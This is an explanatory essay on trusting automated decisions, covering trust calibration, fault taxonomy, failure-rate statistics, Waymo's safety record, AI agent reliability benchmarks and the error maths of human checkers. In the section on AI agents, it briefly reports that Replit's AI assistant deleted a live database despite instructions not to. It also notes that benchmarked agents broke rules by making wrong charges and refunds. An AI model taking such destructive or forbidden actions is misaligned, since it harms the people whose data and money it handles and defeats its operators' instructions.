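# When to trust automated decisions, given that machines fail and people make mistakes

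## What does it mean to trust an automated decision, and what makes trust warranted?

An automated decision is a choice or recommendation that a machine produces, whether or not a person has to approve it before it takes effect. Autopilots, programs that read medical scans, software that scores benefit claims and driverless taxis all produce them. Nearly all of these systems also involve people, including engineers who design them, staff who configure them and enter data, and workers who check the output or step in when the machine stops. Both the machine and the people can go wrong. Research on when to rely on the result comes mainly from human factors psychology (the study of how people work with equipment), dependability engineering, computer science and philosophy. These fields developed largely separately, and their researchers use some of the same words, especially "trust" and "error",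 to mean different things.

A minor incident in Texas illustrates most of the problem. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Jaguar belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The order of events comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi,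 Michigan, whose job is to advise the cars. Another car went by. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Waymo had already recalled its cars' software in December 2025, after at least 19 earlier illegal passes of stopped school buses (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) describes a later federal query into whether the fix was adequate.

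Whether the decision to drive on deserved trust depends on when the car asks an agent for help and what it does with the answer, as well as on how often each of them is wrong. In Austin, the car stopped before anyone else did and moved off only after an agent gave it a wrong answer, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car alone misjudges one stopped school bus in 100 and that agents answer one question in 100 wrongly. If the car asks only about the buses it would otherwise misjudge, and agents do as well on those as on any others, the pair will pass one bus in 10,000. If the car asks about every bus and always follows the answer, the pair will pass one in 100, and the car's own skill at recognising buses will make no difference. The car's and the agents' separate records are the same in both cases, so they would not be enough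 to settle whether the decision deserved trust, even if Waymo published the agents' record.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most human factors research now uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust, in this definition, is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the machine is wrong, has no need to trust it.

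Reliance is acting on what the system outputs or does. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because the two do not always occur together. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice. So a count of how often people accept a machine's output measures reliance, and only indirectly measures trust.

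Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and Lee and See equate it with the automation's actual capability. They call a person's trust calibrated when it matches that capability, overtrust when it exceeds it, and distrust when it falls short. Calibration on average isn't enough. Trust can also have high or low resolution, meaning that it changes a lot or only a little when capability changes, and it can be more or less specific. A passenger with functionally specific trust in a robotaxi might trust it to keep its lane but not to drive near school buses. Temporally specific trust changes over time, for instance by dropping when fog comes in.

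People base their trust in automation on three sorts of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Reliability, the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions, is part of performance. Someone could know all of Waymo's performance figures but nothing about its process, including that a person in Michigan might supply the deciding answer.

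Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. In Lee and See's example, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means neglecting or under-using automation, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If the condition occurs in one reading in 1,000, an alarm that never misses it but also sounds on one per cent of normal readings will give about ten false alarms for every true one. Abuse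 occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

Over-reliance and under-reliance also have a narrower sense, which applies to single decisions. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. A doctor who always follows a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will over-rely on it once in this sense, but may still have the best policy available. The Austin case is also unusual because the machine relied on the person.

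### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compares two programs that sort cases into two classes, each right half the time. The first guesses at random. The second is usually right about some groups of people and usually wrong about others, and an explanation of how it works shows which. A user of the second program can therefore anticipate when it will be right and trust it on those cases. The paper concludes that people trust a machine to keep to a particular "contract", meaning a stated function, rather than trusting it in general, and that the contract holds only in a certain context. For example, a program that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with unusual features, although the task looks the same.

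A machine is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if that ability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues test for this by imagining a change to the machine. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look polished. Good screens and good predictions often go together, since both cost money, but if somebody secretly made the predictions worse, the user would trust the program just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. If the user's trust would fall along with the predictions, it is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest running this as an experiment by measuring trust, degrading or improving the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

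Unwarranted trust can turn out well. If someone trusts a program because its screens are beautiful, and the program happens to be excellent, they will never come to harm, but only by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a similar distinction from philosophy, in which trust can be well grounded, because it matches the system, but not justified, because the person had no indication that it would match. Someone can also be trustworthy when others have good reason not to trust them. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) imagine an impeccably trustworthy person about whom a joker has spread misleading evidence. People who have seen only that evidence ought not to trust that person.

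So whether trust is warranted depends on evidence about the contract in question. That evidence can come from the machine's reasoning, if the user can follow it and knows roughly what good reasoning on the task looks like. More often it comes from the machine's behaviour, as judged by an expert, observed in use, or measured on test cases. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on behaviour is trust in the evaluation. Such trust is warranted only if the test data resemble the cases to come, conditions have not changed much since the evaluation, and the score measures what the contract covers.

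Their account concerns one user and one model. When a decision also passes through people, the contract has to cover them too. In Austin it would be something like "the car stays put while a school bus has its stop arms out, even if it asks an agent for help and gets a bad answer". A parent at the bus stop whose confidence rests on how well the car's sensors detect buses does not meet the test for warranted trust, because that confidence would not change if Waymo replaced its agents with careless ones. The parent may be right about the sensors, but the confidence is unwarranted as trust in what the car will do after asking for help.

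### Trust or only reliance?

Many philosophers object to talk of trusting machines at all. They usually start from Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished relying on a person's good will from relying on their dependable habits, and called only the first "trust". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes the passage and notes that, on many accounts of this type, no one can trust an AI. The difference shows in how people react to failure, since they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret but only disappointed when a lift breaks down.

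*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses the distinction between trust and reliance to argue against a European Commission expert group whose guidelines count AI technology itself among the things people should be able to trust. On Ryan's analysis, trusting someone to do something means having confidence that they will do it, believing them competent, being vulnerable to what they do, risking betrayal, and supposing that they act from good will or from a commitment to the relationship. AI can satisfy the first three conditions. It fails the other two because it has no feelings, so the truster's dependence cannot move it, and because it cannot bear responsibility. A "rational" account of trust requires only a sound prediction of behaviour, and AI fully meets that requirement, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. If a sexist employer treats the women on his staff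 properly only because he fears legal sanctions, they can predict his conduct and rely on it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

Kelp and Simion answer by basing trustworthiness on obligations rather than motives. On their account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to do what it ought to do, and a thing with a function ought to perform it, at least when it is working normally in normal conditions. A heart ought to pump blood, and a satnav ought to give an accurate route. To explain betrayal, they borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but he doesn't owe you any, so you have no grounds for feeling betrayed. They argue that if betrayal depends on what one is entitled to expect, a machine with a function can betray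 people after all.

They also make a practical argument. AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them, even if philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. This argument seems the weaker of the two. It shows that people's attitudes to machines have consequences, but Ryan could accept that without conceding that a machine can deserve trust in Baier's sense.

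The obligation account also has an awkward consequence. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and it might do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching, and for nothing else. They may be right, but this brings them close to the view of Jacovi and colleagues that users learn very little from hearing a system called "trustworthy" unless they are also told what it is trustworthy for.

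The dispute remains open. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) faults Ryan for applying the standards of human relationships to machines without justifying this. *Contextual Trust* (2023) develops the idea that trust is an unquestioning attitude, which a person can take towards a phone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately adopts the broad sense of trust but concedes that talk of trustworthy AI risks making machines seem human.

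Both camps want evidence of competence, so who is right matters little for predicting whether a decision will be correct. It matters more when something goes wrong. Ryan worries mainly that calling a machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the companies that build and operate it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a duality of trust that could address this worry, in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. In the Austin case, people would rely on the car and trust Waymo and its agent.

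The philosopher Fei Song suggests that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines if the humans in it are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part of it has good will and works reliably. Their objection also applies to ordinary accidents. A conscientious agent and a sound car could still pass a school bus together if, for example, the video reached the agent too late to show the bus's lights.

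Some philosophers hold that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On that view, a hospital that has a radiologist review every automated reading does not trust the system. Under Lee and See's definition, the hospital can trust the system and still check it, so that definition is more useful for deciding how much checking a decision needs.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that help describe where a decision went wrong. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error can disappear harmlessly, for instance when new data overwrite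 it. When a component fails, its failure becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it, where it may cause further errors and failures.

In Austin the agent's job was to supply a correct answer, so the "No" was a failure of remote assistance and, for the car, an external fault. It presumably produced an error in the car's stored picture of the scene, equivalent to "no active school bus here", and the car failed when it drove on. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can do damage only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. On their scheme, then, the agent's answer cannot be the whole explanation, and something in the car's design must have let that answer outweigh the presence of a bus with flashing lights.

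They also define trust as accepted dependence. One system trusts another to the extent that it makes no provision for the other's failures, and this trust may be unthinking or even unwilling. By this definition, the car trusted the agent a great deal.

Service is correct here when the system does what it is for, which its written specification may fail to capture. If a scan reader normally misses three tumours in 100, each miss is a failure even though the reader has not malfunctioned. Most writers outside this branch of engineering call a wrong output an error. A failing system may deliver the wrong content, deliver its output at the wrong time, or halt and deliver nothing. Some failures set off a warning and others do not, and the warning mechanism can itself fail by staying silent or raising a false alarm. Failures range from minor ones, whose harm is about as large as the benefit of correct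 service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater.

### Human error and where it enters

The usual classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, as when someone presses the wrong button. In a lapse, the plan is also sound but memory fails, as when someone forgets a step. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. The agent's "No" could have been a slip, if the agent saw the lights and hit the wrong key, or a mistake, if the agent looked at the picture and judged that the lights were off. The remedy depends on which it was, because a better button layout doesn't help an agent who misreads the picture.

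Reason also distinguished active errors, whose effects appear almost at once, from latent errors, which designers, managers or maintenance staff make well before an accident and which stay hidden until circumstances expose them. Avižienis and colleagues use "latent error" to mean an undetected error in a system's state, and their term "dormant fault" is closer to Reason's meaning. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that not all honest errors are accidents, because some happen when people or whole organisations lack the competence for the job.

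People can introduce errors at six points in an automated decision.

| Point | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designers overlook a situation or build in a bad rule | A hypothetical car that lets a single remote answer overrule its sensors |
| Set-up | Someone chooses the wrong settings | The "configuration faults" of Avižienis and colleagues, such as a wrong network or security parameter |
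| Input | Someone enters wrong or incomplete data | A clerk types the wrong income into a benefit claim |
| Checking | A person accepts a wrong output, or changes a right one | The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who did not correct the ship's course |
| Answering a request for help | The machine refers a case to a person, who gets it wrong | The remote agent's "No" in Austin |
| Takeover | A person takes control too late, badly or not at all | Pilots who, as Lee and See recount, left the autopilot engaged as it crashed their Airbus A320 |

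A design or set-up error recurs in every case that triggers it until somebody finds it, whereas a wrong answer from a remote agent spoils one decision. The agent is no less important, however. People who answer requests for help or take over from a machine mostly see cases the machine could not handle, so their accuracy on everyday cases is poor evidence of how well they will handle these.

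## How can anyone know how often an automated system fails?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, so it depends on what someone chose to count as a failure and as use. When the driverless Jaguar passed the school bus in Austin, the trip added a few yards to Waymo's published mileage and no crash to its record. The trip went fine by Waymo's main safety measures, but a parent at the bus stop would have counted it as a failure.

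### What a reliability claim contains

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. It counts unacceptable conduct as failure, along with wrong results. For example, a program has failed if it completes its task but opens records it had no permission to read. A program that detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person is working correctly.

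The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the claim covers. Waymo's record comes from cities with hardly any snow, so it supports no claim about driving in snow. The claim also has to be about the whole system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no part seems to have failed when examined alone.

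Evidence of this kind goes out of date because it comes from a particular configuration of the system. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow and to retest the affected parts. The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same, as when a new kind of user starts using it. Some systems alter themselves as they learn, and each change they keep creates a new version that needs new tests. Few operators could repeat every test after every small update, so somebody has to judge which of the old evidence still applies.

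### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has made 1,000 decisions, and careful checking has found no failures. Let p be the chance that it fails on any one decision. Assume that p stays the same throughout, and that a failure on one decision makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 would come up about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean run is strong evidence that p is lower than that. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would come up more than a third of the time, so it can't rule that value out. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

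(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

For a test of 1,000 decisions with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. An office that used such a system to decide a million benefit claims a year could still get 3,000 of them wrong. One failure in a test of n decisions raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

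In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock ran the calculation in reverse for self-driving cars, starting from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average at the time. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports as 275 million miles. A death-free drive of that length would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Other goals need up to hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test fleets of the day would take tens or hundreds of years to cover such distances. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety for deaths and injuries.

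The rule is also too generous when failures cluster. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from four companies for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, which would be weak evidence of improvement if the events were independent. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. With this extra variation taken into account, Waymo's trend is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

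### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want the most dangerous failures to be far rarer than in any of these examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as a model for AI. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

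Two papers from 1993 made this the basis of a general argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low. Statistical models that extrapolate from the gaps between successive bugs do not solve the problem, because they too need long periods of observation. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by calculating how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If someone initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After one year without a failure, the chance of a second is therefore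 50%, and being 99% sure of one more year would take 99 years without a failure.

The usual reply is that engineers have other evidence. They can keep a design simple, prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, follow strict development standards and cite the record of similar products. They can also use redundancy. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. A company can test each channel for the necessary 300,000 hours.

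Butler and Finelli have a strong reply to the redundancy argument. Multiplying the channels' failure rates works only if the channels fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. (The next section considers what happens when two decision makers fail on the same cases.) Littlewood and Strigini accepted that the other evidence has value, but saw no way to turn it into a number as small as one in a billion. A proof, for instance, doesn't show that the specification was right. Design evidence can therefore make a very low failure rate believable without measuring it. Such evidence is also harder to get for modern AI. Pan and colleagues point out that engineers could read the rules inside older expert systems, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

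### Waymo's 271 million miles

Crashes that injure people are common enough to measure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58.

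Waymo's crash data in the comparison come from reports that federal rules require. The human data come from police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but dividing one crash by 200 miles would make the humans look twice as safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles, describes the method.

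The most debatable step is a correction for unreported crashes. Many minor collisions go unreported, and a federal estimate suggests that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, by a factor of about 1.5 if the estimate is right. Without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a figure that includes no such correction, so the finding of a large reduction does not depend on this step.

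To deal with the reporting gap, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, went through the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and set aside incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads remained. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall result varied a lot by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury result closely matches Waymo's own figure, which was calculated by a different method. This is good reason to believe Waymo's figure, although both calculations use mileage that Waymo supplied.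 IIHS could not work out a rate for any other company because no others disclose their driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes the same restriction on earlier studies that compare crash rates.

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. The company says it would like to compare them with sober drivers or with taxis, but nobody has the mileage figures for those groups. Its results therefore don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver.

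The crash rate is also a poor measure of how often the software makes mistakes, since it includes every crash regardless of blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The statistics also leave out some of the software's mistakes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't equipped to drive on, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The contact rule is fair as a comparison, since police records also omit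 untouched vehicles, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much harm the software causes.

A safety record also becomes outdated as the software changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, which is reasonable because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Some of those miles are therefore weak evidence about the cars now on the road. The fleet's rapid growth limits this problem. Understanding AI puts the total at 127 million miles in September 2025, so more than half of the record is newer than that. Still, if a release became slightly more dangerous in one rare situation, the average would hardly change. Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and a written safety argument to approve each new release.

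### What the mileage shows about deaths

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) observed that Waymo's first seven million miles were too few to support claims about more serious accidents. Waymo's record is now long enough to support claims about serious injuries but not deaths, as the company acknowledges. It counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and publishes no separate comparison for them.

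The 271.3 million miles nearly reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. NBC Bay Area reporter Shaban described the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled off the road to park, and the rider landed in front of another vehicle and later died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo, but that death is outside the period and cities that Waymo analyzed.

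If the first two were the only fatal crashes in the record, the rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles. The 95% upper bound would be 2.3, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers every kind of American road and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles. Still, based on deaths alone, Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

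There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. They have far fewer serious crashes, so they should also cause far fewer deaths if about the same share of those crashes are fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both arguments depend on the software having no rare, deadly fault that human drivers lack. Cars that share software can also all fail on the same day, even after millions of miles without trouble. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

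### Measuring AI agents

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking. Pan and colleagues observe that hardly anyone records how much these agents are used, so failure rates cannot be calculated from reports of failures. For example, Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite being instructed not to, but the incident doesn't show how many other jobs it did safely.

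Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of agents in the laboratory. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team divided reliability into four dimensions, all separate from accuracy.

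| Dimension | Test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task five times under the same conditions | Low in every model; agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, make tools fail at random, change data formats | Most models coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many did worse after a mere rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Average confidence has become more accurate; on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
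| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed in 60% of their runs on the same five tasks can have very different scores. If the first always succeeds at the same three tasks and always fails at the other two, p is 1 or 0 for each task and its consistency is 1. If the second succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An owner could safely give the first agent the three tasks it can do, but the second might approve a refund request one day and refuse the same request the next.

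Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest may be because a larger model has more ways to tackle a task. The finding on predictability matters most for anyone deciding which outputs to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the 30% that failed.

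Reliability would need no separate attention if agents improved until they always succeeded, since they would then also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but expect harder tasks to keep agents below 100% accuracy. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the two in the example.

The study has limits, most of which its researchers acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged safety also makes mistakes. The team turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where it could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Five runs are also very few. An agent that succeeds at a task all five times could still fail at it 45% of the time, by the exact form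 of the calculation behind the 3/n rule. All three companies have since released newer models, and the results for GPT-5.5 can't be assumed to hold for its successors without new tests.

### How errors compound

A low failure rate per step can produce a high failure rate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

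Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that each step fails independently of the others, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without support for that assumption. Suppose the agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step is still right 99% of the time, yet the agent completes 99% of its tasks. If every 100-step task instead contained exactly one wrong step, the success rate per step would also be 99%, but the agent would complete no tasks. A success rate per step is therefore of little use for estimating how many tasks an agent completes unless someone has also measured how the errors are distributed across tasks.

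Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If errors were independent, a check that caught and corrected nine in ten would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%, as long as it did not tend to miss the hardest errors and never made a correct step wrong.

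## Does adding a person make the decision more reliable?

The last estimate holds only if the checker never makes a correct step wrong. Human checkers sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, and this can do more harm than the errors they catch would have done. So knowing that a person reviews a machine's decisions, or even catches most of its mistakes, isn't enough to show that the review makes the decisions more reliable.

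### The error rate of a machine with a checker

Let p be the machine's error rate. The miss rate, m, is the share of the machine's errors that the checker lets through, and the false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that the checker changes to wrong ones. A final decision can be wrong because the machine erred and the checker missed it, which happens in a share p × m of all cases. It can also be wrong because the machine was right and the checker spoiled its output, which happens in a share (1 − p) × f. The joint error rate is the sum:

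p·m + (1 − p)·f

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses this equation for the cancers that people miss when they read breast X-rays with a computer's help.

Suppose an office's software gets 5% of benefit claims wrong, and a clerk who reviews every decision misses 40% of the errors. In 1,000 claims the software makes 50 errors, of which the clerk corrects 30 and misses 20. If the clerk also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors, and the error rate drops from 5% to 3.9%. But if the clerk wrongly changes 4% of them, that adds 38 errors, and the rate rises to 5.8%. The office would then make fewer errors without the clerk, even though the clerk catches most of the software's mistakes.

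The clerk helps only by correcting more decisions than they spoil, which means that p(1 − m) must be greater than (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

f/(1 − m) < p/(1 − p)

For this clerk, f has to stay below about 3.2%.

The condition gets stricter as machines improve. If the software is wrong in only 0.1% of claims and the clerk still misses 40% of its errors, f must stay below about 0.06%. In 100,000 claims, the software would make 100 errors and the clerk would correct 60, so the clerk would have to spoil fewer than 60 of the other 99,900 decisions to reduce the total. A clerk who spoiled 2% of them would add almost 2,000 errors, and the joint error rate would be about 20 times the software's own. The formula can also be written as f + p(m − f), which approaches f as p approaches zero. If an office keeps improving its software but its clerks don't change, nearly all the remaining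 errors will eventually be ones the clerks introduced.

Clerks might not go on as before, of course. Someone who knows that the software is nearly always right may override it less often, which lowers f, but may also look less carefully, which raises m. (The next section covers why people miss errors.)

Few offices could work out m and f from their ordinary records, which usually show how many decisions the staff changed but not how many of the changes were right. If the clerk changes 49 decisions in 1,000, the decisions become more reliable overall if 30 of the changes were corrections, but less reliable if only 20 were. To work out m and f, somebody has to establish the right answer independently, both for the decisions the clerk changed and for those the clerk left alone. Where more than two answers are possible, changing one wrong answer to another also counts as a miss.

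### Failing on the same cases

It is tempting to treat the machine and the person as two separate safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of fraudulent claims, and a clerk who examines every claim separately lets through 10%. If they fail independently, 0.5% of the frauds will get past both. If their failures are correlated, the share is:

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

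Here a and b are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% of the frauds get past both safeguards, five times as many as you would get by multiplying a and b.

A correlation like this can arise without any contact between the filter and the clerk. Suppose one fraud in ten involves a skilful forgery. The filter passes 41% of the forgeries and 1% of the other frauds, or 5% overall. The clerk passes 60% of the forgeries and 4.4% of the others, or 10% overall. Within each group, their failures are independent. But about a quarter of the forgeries and hardly any of the other frauds get past both, which adds up to 2.5% of all frauds.

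Software engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s, when some hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee assigned each input a difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen team's program would fail on it. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of the squared difficulty. Unless all inputs are equally difficult, this is larger than the square of the average difficulty, which would be the chance if the programs failed independently. So even independently written programs tend to fail together. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, and so may find different inputs hard. The chance that both programs fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. If the inputs that are hard with one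 method are easy with the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Strigini and colleagues apply the same idea to a person and a machine reading X-rays. They point out that a machine can be very useful when it is especially good at finding the cancers people tend to miss, even if it is much worse at finding most others. A more accurate machine might add less if it found only the cancers that people would have found anyway.

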